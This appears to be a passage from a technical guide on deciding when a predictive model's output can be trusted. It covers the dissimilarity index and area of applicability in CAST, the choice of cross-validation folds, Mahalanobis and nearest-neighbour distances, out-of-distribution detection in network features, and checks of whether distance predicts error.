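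The current default threshold is the largest of these DIs after removing outliers. An outlier is a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile, where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. If the middle half of the hospital's training DIs runs from 0.10 to 0.26, the threshold is 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.50. CAST, the free program that carries out the procedure, uses this value or the largest training DI, whichever is smaller, according to the code in *Calculate Dissimilarity Index of training data* (Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, 2024).

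Recording only that a case is "inside" leaves out how close it is to the edge. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate trade through ports, with a model trained on ports in the United States. None of 35 Russian ports had a DI above the largest in the American data, but 33 of them were in the top quarter of that range.

A low DI also doesn't guarantee a good prediction, as the sawmill's infected beams illustrate. Meyer and Pebesma call the AOA "a precondition for reliable predictions". *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) describes a related problem with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from satellite images. Irrigated cropland in one region can have an embedding close to that of forest in another, so a forest model could mistake the cropland for forest while the DI stays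 low. The nearest-neighbour distance also doesn't show whether the new case has one close neighbour or fifty, so the local point density (LPD) counts them.

### The 972 simulations

To choose a threshold, Meyer and Pebesma needed maps on which they knew the true value everywhere, so they invented an environmental variable for all of Europe. They calculated it from six of 19 climate variables, such as the temperature of the warmest quarter and the rainfall of the driest month, and varied the formula to produce 81 versions. For each version they drew three random samples each of 25, 50, 75 and 100 locations, which gave 972 simulations.

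In each one they trained a random forest on the sampled locations with all 19 climate variables as inputs. They estimated its error by cross-validation with ten random folds, then predicted the variable for all of Europe and compared the result with the truth. They tried six thresholds, namely the 0.25, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles of the training DIs and their maximum. (The 0.95 quantile is the value that 95 per cent of them do not exceed.)

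The 0.95 quantile worked best, giving an average difference of only 0.002 between the true RMSE inside the AOA and the cross-validation RMSE. In the simulation the paper describes in detail, the invented variable ran from 0 to 1, the sample had 50 locations and the threshold was 0.59. The cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, and the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the AOA but 0.38 outside it.

The gap of 0.002 is less impressive than it seems. It is an average over all the simulations, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so a single model can be much further off. Meyer and Pebesma also chose the quantile because it gave a small gap in these same simulations, so the gap is not an independent test of that choice. The simulations used only random samples and random forests. The invented variable followed exactly from the climate inputs, so nearly all the error came from poor coverage, the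 only cause that a distance can detect. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the DI and the error when the inputs predict the outcome poorly, and they stated reservations about their own 0.95 recommendation.

They later dropped it, although RDocumentation's *aoa*, a help page for an early version of CAST, still lists 0.95 as the default. In the 2021 version of the paper, the default became the largest DI after removing outliers, and Meyer and Pebesma again found that the error inside the AOA was similar on average to the cross-validation error. In the detailed simulation, the threshold rose to 0.64 and the error inside the AOA stayed at 0.07. The manual for the July 2026 release of CAST, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026), keeps the new rule. The gap of 0.002 therefore comes from the old rule.

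### How the choice of folds moves the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on the assignment of cases to folds, especially when the training cases are clustered. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 50 tight clusters of ten training locations. With random folds, nearly every held-out location has an almost identical neighbour in another fold, so the training DIs and the error are both small. If each fold holds out whole clusters, the model predicts over longer distances, and the DIs and the error rise.

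| Folds | Cross-validation RMSE | True RMSE inside the AOA | Size of the AOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.019 | 0.022 | Small |
| Whole clusters | 0.036 | 0.046 | Much larger |

In both rows the error figure roughly fits its own AOA, although the true error is higher than the figure by about a sixth in the first row and over a quarter in the second. Mixing the rows is the serious mistake, because quoting the error of 0.019 for the larger area would understate the true error by more than half.

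A larger area of applicability (AOA) is not a sign of a better model. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 100 random locations in Europe and another on 100 in ten clusters. The AOA threshold was 0.411 for the random sample and 0.771 for the clustered one. The clustered model's AOA covered more of Europe (over 96 per cent, against 90 per cent), but its true RMSE inside the AOA was higher (0.078, against 0.044).

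Folds can also be too far apart. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon basin with several sampling patterns. Random folds gave distances that were too short unless the sample was random, and large spatial blocks gave distances that were too long unless the model had to predict for an entirely new region. Blocks that are too large overstate the model's error in use and raise the threshold, so more distant cases fall within it.

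One recommendation is to choose folds so that the distances in cross-validation match the distances between the training cases and the cases on which people will use the model. A method for doing this tries many ways of grouping the training cases and keeps the one with the closest match. The choice of folds can change the estimated error considerably. When Meyer and colleagues predicted the number of plant species at sites across South America, the same inputs gave an RMSE of 24 species with random folds and 33 with matched folds.

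At the hospital, a cluster might be several records of one patient. Random folds would split these records between the training and held-out data, so the hospital should hold out whole patients. To find out whether the model will work at other hospitals, it needs data from several hospitals and should hold out one at a time.

Matched folds fit only the use people chose them for. If the hospital later applies the model to a different group of patients, it could repeat the cross-validation with folds that are further apart. In one simulation, Meyer and Pebesma raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.79 by combining ten cross-validations with different distances between folds. This is legitimate because it measures the error at the longer distances, but the hospital has to adopt the new, usually higher error figure together with the new threshold. Raising the threshold alone would extend the boundary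 without any new evidence.

### Training data or validated cases as the reference set

Meyer and Pebesma measure distance from the training data. This causes no difficulty in cross-validation, because every training case is also held out at some point and has a measured error. But many models are tested on a separate set of cases, and people then have to choose whether to measure distance from the training set or the test set.

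The distance from a new case to the independently validated cases measures how far the new case departs from the validated population. This distance indicates whether anybody has measured the model's accuracy on similar cases, whereas the distance to the training data indicates only whether the model had similar cases to learn from.

| New case is close to | What people know about it |
|---|---|
| Training data and validated cases | The model learned from similar cases, and the test measured its error on them |
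| Training data only | The model learned from similar cases, but its error on them is unmeasured |
| Validated cases only | The model extrapolates, but the test measured how well it does so |
| Neither | The model extrapolates, and nobody has measured the result |

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 200 patients over 80. The training data do not change, so the 85-year-old patient still has a DI of 0.86. But if one of the 200 is 84 with a creatinine of 1.6, the nearest validated case is only 0.05 away. The 85-year-old is now inside the validated envelope, even if the test found large errors for this group. In that case, the model's accuracy is poor but known, and the hospital can decide whether it is good enough.

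The opposite case is more dangerous. A developer may train a model on hundreds of thousands of patients from many hospitals and then test it at only one. Most new patients will be close to someone in the training data, so a DI measured from those data will be low nearly everywhere, even for kinds of patient absent from the test.

Some models have no usable training set. The sawmill's formula might come from a textbook, and a company may not share the data behind a commercial model. Users can still build a reference set from cases where they have compared the model's prediction with the outcome.

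To measure distance from validated cases, the hospital can keep the scaling and weights and replace the reference set in step 3 with those cases. It also needs a new threshold, because the old one describes how far held-out cases were from training data. To set one, it could calculate the distance from each validated patient to the nearest other validated patient and apply the same outlier rule, again treating all records of one patient as a unit. This is a reasonable extension of the method, but the 972 simulations did not test it.

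A related check in CAST, according to its 2026 manual, compares how far a separate test set and the new cases each are from the training data. If the new cases are generally further away, the test was easier than the actual use. Similar distances don't show that the new cases resemble the test cases, because distance doesn't measure direction. The test patients might differ from the training patients in age, and the new patients by the same amount in creatinine. Measuring the distance from the new patients to the test patients would reveal this.

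Linnenbrink and colleagues note that researchers agree the ideal evidence is a random sample, with known outcomes, of the cases on which people will use the model. Such a sample gives the average error for that use directly, without a distance calculation. It is less informative about an unusual individual case, for which the distance remains useful.

### Missing values and categories

The distance formula needs a number for every input. Meyer's *Area of Applicability*, the code of an earlier release of CAST, gives no DI to a case with any missing numerical value. If the data are a table rather than a map, the code first labels every case as inside the AOA and changes the label only when the DI is above the threshold, so a case without a DI stays labeled "inside". Users should look for missing DIs first and treat those cases as unknown.

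Replacing a missing value with the average can be just as misleading. Suppose nobody measured the 85-year-old's creatinine and the hospital enters the average of 1.0. If the reference set has an 80-year-old with that value, the distance is 0.25 and the DI is 0.19, well within the threshold. The true value of 1.6 would have put the patient outside it. It is safer to calculate the DI for several plausible values and check whether the results all fall on the same side of the threshold.

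For a category such as the type of ward, CAST creates a variable for each type, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and gives each variable the full weight of the original input. It then standardises the variables, which makes rare categories count for more. If half the patients are in a ward, the standard deviation of its variable is 0.5, so a patient in that ward and one elsewhere differ by 1/0.5 = 2 standard deviations. If only 1 per cent are in the ward, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the difference is about 10 standard deviations. So patients in a rare ward are far from everybody else, whether or not the ward matters for the prediction. CAST's code (Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher) prints a warning that its treatment of categories is still under development. Gower distance is an alternative for data that mix numbers and categories, and the 2026 manual lists it as an option for some of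 CAST's other functions.

The earlier release codes a category that never occurred in training as 0 on every yes-or-no variable, which can make it count as closer to the known categories than they are to each other. Suppose the training data contain two wards of equal size. Two patients from different wards differ by 2 on both variables, a distance of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 before weighting. A patient from a third, unknown ward differs from any training patient on only one variable, a distance of 2. A separate rule should put patients from unknown categories outside the envelope whatever their DI.

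### Searching a large reference set

The simplest search compares every new case with every reference case, and this is still the default in CAST. Schumacher and colleagues studied South American plants using 703 sites and 226,962 map cells, which would require about 160 million distances. They warn of very long computation times for larger data sets and suggest using a random subset of the training data. Removing reference cases can lengthen a nearest-neighbour distance but never shorten it, so users should recalculate the threshold from the same subset. Otherwise, they will reject too many cases.

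Most of the remaining work needs doing only once. For a large map, Meyer and colleagues recommend calculating and storing the training DIs and the threshold, then processing the map in tiles. A hospital with 100,000 reference patients must compare about five billion pairs during setup. Each new patient then requires only 100,000 distances, which an ordinary computer can calculate in a fraction of a second.

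## Choosing the features and the distance measure

Measuring distance requires deciding which features to compare and how to combine the differences, and a poor decision on either can make a very unusual case look ordinary. The dissimilarity index compares the model's own inputs and adds up the differences one input at a time, but other choices are possible. For example, comparing ratios of length to diameter would have made the foam that hit *Columbia* look like Crater's test pieces, while comparing volumes would not have.

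### Allowing for correlation

Suppose the sawmill's longer test beams were usually thicker, with a correlation of 0.9 between length and thickness. In standardised units, one new beam is at (1, 1), one standard deviation above average in both length and thickness. Another is at (1, −1), equally long but one standard deviation thinner than average. Both are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre of the data in ordinary distance, yet the engineers tested many long, thick beams and hardly any long, thin ones.

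Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

D(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Here *x* is the list of features and μ their averages. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two standardised inputs *a* and *b* with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

D² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²).

For the long, thick beam at (1, 1), D² is (1 − 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 1.05, so its distance from the centre is 1.03. For the long, thin beam at (1, −1), D² is (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20, so its distance is 4.47, more than four times as large.

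Multiplying an input by a weight doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance rescales to match and cancels the weight. A hospital that switched to this measure would therefore lose the dissimilarity index's importance weights without warning. The measure is also sensitive to errors in the covariance when inputs are almost duplicates. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the distance of the long, thin beam would be 14.1. With more inputs than cases, Σ has no inverse, so analysts usually add a small constant to its diagonal to get one.

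### Leverage and the average distance to the nearest cases

Leverage is a related measure from linear regression:

h = *x*ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹*x*,

where X has one row for each training case. It shows how strongly noise in the training data affects the prediction at *x*. If the regression has an intercept and *n* training cases, h = 1/*n* + D²/(*n* − 1). With 400 beams, the leverage is 0.005 at (1, 1) and 0.053 at (1, −1). Way2Drug describes a chemistry program, GUSAR, that treats a compound as outside the applicability domain (the chemists' name for the region where a model is reliable) if its leverage exceeds the 99th percentile among the training compounds.

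Leverage and the Mahalanobis distance above both measure how far a point is from the centre of the data, so they don't reveal a gap there. The patient of 172 cm and 77 kg is unlike the jockeys and rugby players on whom the dose formula was tested, but has almost the lowest possible leverage because the patient is close to their overall average.

Measuring the distance to the nearest cases reveals such a gap. The Mahalanobis formula can also measure the distance between two cases if one of them replaces μ. *Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability Methods for Quantifying the Applicability Domain* (Toplak, Močnik and colleagues) defines one measure for molecules as the sum of the Mahalanobis distances to the *k* nearest training compounds.

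The average is less sensitive than a single nearest distance to one stray or mistyped record. In this invented example, the two measures disagree about which patient is further from the reference set:

| New patient | Distances to the five nearest cases | Nearest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

If the first patient's neighbour at 0.05 is a data-entry error, the average is the better measure. But the average can miss small groups that the validation included. If the test included three patients with a rare disease and *k* is 5, a fourth patient just like them will seem far away, because two of the five distances in the average come from patients without the disease.

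A single threshold can also be too generous in some regions and too strict in others. Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, give each training compound its own radius, calculated from the distances to its neighbours, and shrink it where the model predicts poorly. Several versions of the model predict each training compound, and the compound's reliability is high if the predictions agree with each other and with the known outcome. A compound with a reliability of 98 per cent loses 2 per cent of its radius, and one at 10.5 per cent loses 89.5 per cent. This can expose "holes" in the middle of the data, where neighbours are plentiful but predictions are poor.

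Work by Aniceto and colleagues also suggests that the distance need not use the model's own features. They predicted whether P-glycoprotein, a protein that pumps drugs out of cells, acts on a compound. A distance based on the 20 molecular descriptors (computed properties of a molecule) that best separated the two outcomes among similar compounds was more useful than one based on all 334 available descriptors or on those in the model. They reason that the model has to separate two kinds of compound, while the distance has to separate good predictions from bad ones. The evidence comes from a single property, so it doesn't establish 20 as a general rule.

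### Why raw distance fails with many inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. When each case is a list that long, the distances between cases can become almost equal.

Suppose there are *d* independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution. The square of one input has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of *d* such squares, so it has a mean of *d* and a variance of 2*d*. Its relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is √(2*d*)/*d* = √(2/*d*). The squared distance between two random cases has the same relative spread, since its mean and standard deviation are both twice as large.

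| Number of inputs | Relative spread of squared distances |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 150,528 | 0.004 |

With 1,000 inputs, two random cases are about 44.7 apart, give or take 1, and even the nearest of 10,000 reference cases is about 41 away. If a case is ordinary in 999 inputs but five standard deviations from the mean in the last, its typical distance from other cases rises only to 45.0. A range check on that input would catch the case, but a check on nearest-neighbour distance would almost certainly miss it.

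Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so real images behave as if they had far fewer inputs than pixels, and the formula exaggerates the problem for them. A more basic fault of pixel distance is that it doesn't reflect how much the scene has changed. Moving a photograph of a runway a few pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values but not the scene, while a small obstacle on the runway changes only a few values.

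Distance from the centre can be misleading when there are many inputs. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) note in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* that cases from a standard normal distribution concentrate at a distance of about √*d* from the centre, where *d* is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, this distance is about 31.6. A case with exactly the average value of every input has a distance of 0, so it passes any upper limit even though no validated case resembles it.

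### Distance in a neural network's features

A neural network that classifies images turns the pixels, layer by layer, into a shorter list of numbers called features, which its last layer uses to predict a class. One common network, ResNet-50, produces 2,048 features. Images with similar content usually have similar features, so researchers measure the distance between images' features instead of between their pixels.

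In out-of-distribution detection, a detector has to tell familiar images from images of kinds that were absent from training. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of the familiar images, then report the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts (the miss rate).

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the two detectors that set the pattern for later work. The detector uses the average features of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes. A new image's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the closest class average. The method assumes that the features within each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class.

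Lee and colleagues also combined scores from several layers, because earlier layers often separated the images better than the final features did. They trained one network on ten classes of small photographs, such as cats and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They detected 55 per cent of these using the final features alone and 91 per cent using the combined layers.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption of normality. Their detector has four steps:

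1. Run every training image through the network and store its final features. Divide each list of features by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, so that all the lists have length 1.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Measure the ordinary distance from the new image to every stored image, and take the *k*-th smallest.
4. Reject the image if this distance is above the threshold.

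The tests used a *k* of 50 for 50,000 small photographs and 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaging the *k* nearest distances worked about as well as taking the *k*-th. A random 1 per cent of the ImageNet photographs, with *k* reduced to 10, gave almost the same miss rate as the full set. Rescaling each feature vector to length 1 mattered far more, cutting the miss rate by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, so without rescaling they can also be far from each other.

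In one ImageNet test, the nearest-neighbour detector had a miss rate of 55 per cent and the Mahalanobis detector 87 per cent. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the Mahalanobis detector had the lower average miss rate across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| *k*-th nearest neighbour, rescaled features | 48.9% |
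| Mahalanobis, original features | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, rescaled features | 34.9% |

The method of Lee and colleagues does not rescale the features, so part of the nearest-neighbour detector's earlier advantage may have come from rescaling. Müller and Hein explain why rescaling helps. If the feature vectors in a class followed a normal distribution, their lengths would be nearly equal, for the same reason that distances concentrate in many dimensions. In many networks the lengths varied widely instead, and images with short feature vectors received low distances whether they were familiar or not. Plain black images often produce short vectors, so the detector could accept them as familiar. Where the lengths were already nearly equal, rescaling helped little or not at all. Plotting the lengths is an easy way to check the assumption before relying on Mahalanobis distance.

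The choice of network affects the miss rate even more than the choice of distance measure. With rescaled Mahalanobis distance, the miss rate ranged from 18 to 53 per cent across the 44 networks, a much wider spread than that between the detectors' averages.

Barkley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using general-purpose networks without further training. They used a single mean and covariance matrix for all the data, so they needed no class labels. With the image model DINOv3, the AUC on two difficult sets of unfamiliar images averaged 0.71 for the smallest version and 0.89 for the largest. A more elaborate detector scored 0.09 lower with the smallest version but only 0.005 lower with the largest.

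For text, they averaged the features over all the words and word fragments in a passage. On requests to a virtual assistant, the AUC rose from 0.79 with BERT, an older language model, to 0.90 with the largest Qwen3 model they tested. But on film reviews mixed with other kinds of text, BERT scored 0.965 and the same Qwen3 model scored 0.951. A larger model is a reasonable first choice, but it does not always do better.

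### When the network discards what makes a case new

A network learns the features that help with its task and may discard the rest. Suppose the sawmill replaced its four measurements with photographs and trained a network on sound beams only. The fungus might stain the wood, but colour would not help predict the strength of sound beams, so the network could learn to ignore it. An infected beam would then have the same features as a sound one.

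*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95 per cent accurate on those classes, but Mahalanobis distance in its features detected dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to distinguish a dog from a cat, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely.

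They separate this problem from a second one, in which the features do contain the difference but a distance computed over all of them obscures it. They trained a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images and counted any difference it could not detect as missing from the features, though a more flexible classifier might find some of it. They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions most useful for one set of unfamiliar images, and its AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar images the model would meet.

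Correcting for correlation can make the second problem worse. Li and colleagues found that detection with one ResNet-50's features improved steadily as they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all features as independent and equally variable.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found the same gap in 19 settings with documents, text and images. A classifier trained with labels could separate the new class well, with AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00, but detectors without labels did worse. The study also found an easy mistake to make when testing a detector. One test treated memos as unfamiliar although the reference set still contained them, and the AUC was 0.326. It rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network.

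The loss of information can be severe when all the training images come from one setting, such as tissue slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training only on slides does not push a network to represent what distinguishes slides from other images, since every training image is a slide. The network keeps mainly the directions that separate one class of tissue from another. An image that is not a slide may then differ from the slides only in directions that the network has suppressed, and both nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance can fail to detect it.

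Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Larger and more broadly trained networks** keep more features. This helps, as the DINOv3 results show, but Li and colleagues found that even the largest DINOv2 model, its predecessor, lacked some of the information needed to separate ImageNet from a set of similar but new classes.
- **Unfamiliar examples in training** can teach a network what to reject, but mainly for cases like those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice. In another test, training with unfamiliar examples reduced accuracy by over 10 per cent on altered images of the familiar classes.
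- **Several networks or a range of plausible parameters** can show disagreement about the right class. As the training data grow, this disagreement shrinks, although unfamiliar cases still exist.
- **Generative models** estimate how probable an input is under the training data. Li and colleagues found that a model with a better fit to familiar data was not consistently better at detecting unfamiliar data.
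- **A second network as a teacher** can preserve information that the first would discard. Yang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce, alongside their normal task, the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. Across eight collections of images, this cut the nearest-neighbour miss rate for images from other settings by about 13 percentage points on average, with no loss of classification accuracy.

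DINOv2's own features have the opposite weakness. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a detector using them missed only 1 per cent of images from other settings but 81 per cent of new classes from the same setting. With tissue slides, for example, it flagged photographs of food but usually missed slides showing an unknown kind of tissue.

One practical option is to measure distance in both the model's own features and those of a general-purpose network, and to look more closely at any case that is far away in either. This produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5 per cent of valid cases, the two together flag between 5 and 10 per cent.

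Some of those alarms will be about harmless differences. A network that ignores lighting may be just as accurate on a darker image, and Li and colleagues point out that designers often want networks to ignore such differences. Losing a feature is dangerous when that feature affects the outcome, as the fungus does, or when none of the available answers is right, as with the dogs.

### Matching the measure to the data

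These are starting points for four common kinds of data, and people still need to test any choice against known errors.

| Data | Features to compare | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | The model's inputs, plus any recorded conditions that may affect the outcome | Weighted nearest-neighbour distance, or Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cases if inputs are strongly correlated | There are usually few inputs and their meanings are known, so people can see which one made a case distant |
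| Molecules | A small set of descriptors related to the property being predicted | Average distance to the *k* nearest compounds, with local thresholds | Most of the hundreds of available descriptors may be irrelevant, and some regions contain many more tested compounds than others |
| Images | Rescaled features from the model itself and from a general-purpose network | Mahalanobis distance or distance to the *k*-th nearest image | Pixel distance is a poor guide to content, and each network can miss differences that the other keeps |
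| Text | Features from a large language model, averaged over the passage | Mahalanobis distance | Averaging makes passages of different lengths comparable, and with a strong model this simple measure does about as well as a more elaborate one |

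## Testing whether distance predicts error

A distance is worth calculating only if the model's errors tend to grow with it. Whether they do depends on the model, the features and the kind of case, so people have to check this against known outcomes before they rely on a threshold. In chemistry, *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* (2024) calls for guidelines that would require such a check. (A QSAR, or quantitative structure–activity relationship, is a model that predicts what a compound does from its structure.)

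### Plotting error against distance

1. Take cases with known outcomes that the model did not learn from. For each one, calculate the distance to the reference set and the error of the prediction.
2. Make sure these cases cover the range of distances expected in use.
3. Sort them by distance, divide them into bands, and calculate the RMSE in each band.
4. Fit a curve that can rise or stay level but cannot fall, so that it does not follow random dips.
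5. If the curve is flat, do not use this measure for this model.

In an invented example, a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay. The hospital tries two distance measures on the same 500 patients, using each measure to divide them into five bands of 100.

| Band | RMSE in days, measure A | RMSE in days, measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Second | 4.4 | 6.0 |
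| Third | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Furthest fifth | 9.5 | 6.6 |

The overall RMSE is 6.3 days under both measures, because the patients and predictions are the same. If the errors are normally distributed, an RMSE from 100 cases typically varies by chance by about 7 per cent, or 0.4 to 0.5 days here. The differences under measure B are no larger than chance would produce, so the hospital should reject that measure. Measure A separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

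The bands are necessary because errors in individual cases vary so much. A poor model is sometimes right by luck, so even a good distance measure correlates only modestly with those errors. The hospital should also look at the values before fitting the curve, because a curve constrained never to fall will come out flat if errors shrink with distance, hiding the problem.

The second step is often the hardest because randomly held-out cases tend to be close to the training data. *A semi-supervised learning framework for quantitative structure-activity regression modelling* (2020) describes a way to create longer distances. For each compound, researchers remove it and all others within a chosen distance δ, train the model on the rest, and predict its activity. They repeat this with larger values of δ to see how quickly accuracy declines. But a larger δ also leaves fewer compounds to train on,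 which can itself raise the error. To separate the two effects, researchers could remove the same number of compounds at random and compare the results.

This method does not work for a fixed model such as the sawmill's formula. Removing beams from the reference set would change the distances but not the predictions, and the formula is no less accurate on a beam just because nobody has tested a similar one. But distance may affect how well the nearest tested beam's error represents the new beam's error. The engineers should therefore take pairs of tested beams and plot the difference between their errors against the distance between them. According to the distance bound, this difference must be small for beams that are close together, apart from noise.

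### Matching the distances met in use

Nearest-neighbour distance matching chooses folds so that the distances in cross-validation resemble those met in use. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a version fast enough for large data sets.

The method measures the distance from each new location to its nearest training location, and from each held-out location to the nearest location in the other folds. It compares the two sets of distances using W, the area between their cumulative distributions. When both sets are the same size, W is the average gap between distances of the same rank. For example, if four new locations are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four held-out locations are at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4, so W is 1.75.

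The program first tests whether the training locations are clustered relative to the new locations. If they are not, it uses random folds. Otherwise it groups the training locations into clusters, trying up to 100 different numbers of clusters, and merges the clusters into the desired number of folds. It keeps the arrangement with the smallest W.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this on a simulated variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 samples for each of five sampling patterns. Matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five patterns, but random folds and large spatial blocks did not. W explained 60 to 73 per cent of the variation in the gap between estimated and true accuracy, so users should report it with the error figure. If W is large even for the best arrangement of folds, the training data cannot reproduce the conditions of the intended use.

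Even a small W does not show that the held-out cases resemble the new ones, because distance does not measure direction.

### Weighting the errors

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, propose adjusting the errors after the test. Their estimate is

estimated loss = Σ w_i · L_i,

where L_i is the loss on held-out case *i* and the weights w_i add up to 1. They choose the weights so that each class of distance, and each class of every important input, has the same share among the held-out cases as among the new ones.

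The sawmill's correction for thick and thin beams is a simple case. Half of its new orders are for thin beams, so the 80 thin beams among the 400 tested are together given half the weight. This raises the estimated error from 7 to 10 per cent.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases count for more. The effective sample size, 1/Σw_i², shows how much precision is lost, and is 256 in this example. If nine in ten orders were for thin beams, the estimated error would be 14 per cent and the effective sample size only 98. If the mill had tested no thin beams, no choice of weights could correct the estimate.

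To get enough distant cases, Brenning and Suesse hold out one location at a time together with all its neighbours within a varying radius. They suggest keeping at least about 80 per cent of the training data each time, to limit the accuracy lost by training on less data. In their main simulation, they drew 200 locations at random, in clusters, or mostly from one end of an environmental gradient. Distance matching removed the bias for the clustered samples but not for those concentrated at one end. Only weighting by both distance and environment, combined with this hold-out method, gave nearly unbiased estimates for all three kinds of sample.

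They then applied the method to a map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2 per cent of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. The weighted error estimates were typically 15 to 35 per cent lower than the unweighted ones, because most of the map is rural. Unweighted validation can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. But the effective sample size was only 63, and nobody knows the true error for the whole map, so this case shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate is right.

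The weights also match each input separately, so a test on jockeys and rugby players could have the right shares of short, tall, light and heavy people and still include nobody of ordinary build.

### The simulation over Europe

Schumacher and colleagues compared how well the dissimilarity index (DI) and the local point density (LPD) predict error. The LPD is the number of training cases within the AOA threshold of a new case. They expected better predictions where more training cases were close.

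They trained two models of Europe, one on 100 random locations and the other on 100 locations in ten clusters. Both models predicted an invented variable like Meyer and Pebesma's, whose true value was therefore known in all 82,405 cells of the map. The cross-validation used matched folds.

| | Random sample | Clustered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation RMSE | 0.054 | 0.105 |
| True RMSE, whole map | 0.101 | 0.109 |
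| True RMSE, inside the AOA | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| True RMSE, outside the AOA (derived) | about 0.29 | about 0.4 |
| Share of the map inside the AOA | 90.1% | about 96% |

Schumacher and colleagues do not report the error outside the AOA, but it follows from their other figures. The mean squared error for the whole map is the average of the values inside and outside, weighted by area. For the random sample,

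0.101² = 0.901 × 0.044² + 0.099 × r²,

which gives r ≈ 0.29, or more than six times the error inside. By the same calculation, the tenth of the map outside the AOA accounts for about 83 per cent of the total squared error. The figure for the clustered sample is less certain, because so little of the map is outside that small differences in the share matter.

For the random sample, cross-validation understated the error of the whole map by almost half. Random sampling should prevent this on average, and it did in the Iberian simulations, but a single sample of 100 can easily miss rare climates that cause very large errors. Cross-validation slightly overstated the error inside the AOA, so a user who stayed there could safely have relied on its estimate.

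To compare DI and LPD, Schumacher and colleagues used cross-validation errors to fit a curve relating each measure to prediction error. They then checked how well each curve predicted the true RMSE of groups of map cells with similar values of that measure, using only cells inside the AOA.

| Measure | R², random sample | R², clustered sample |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| LPD | 0.74 | 0.71 |

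The LPD predicted error better than the DI for both samples, especially the clustered one. Where the LPD was low, the true error exceeded the cross-validation estimate even though the cells were inside the AOA. For the clustered sample, the curve based on the DI underestimated the error at high values, where a warning matters most. The curve based on the LPD greatly overestimated the error in some areas.

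These R² values describe groups of cells, so they do not mean that the LPD explains 74 per cent of the variation in individual errors. They also come from only one random and one clustered sample, and the relation may be weaker for real outcomes, which do not follow exactly from the inputs. Schumacher and colleagues also mapped real plant diversity in South America, where the western Amazon had a low DI but few similar training sites. The shortage of similar sites suggests larger errors there, but the true number of species is unknown for most of the map.

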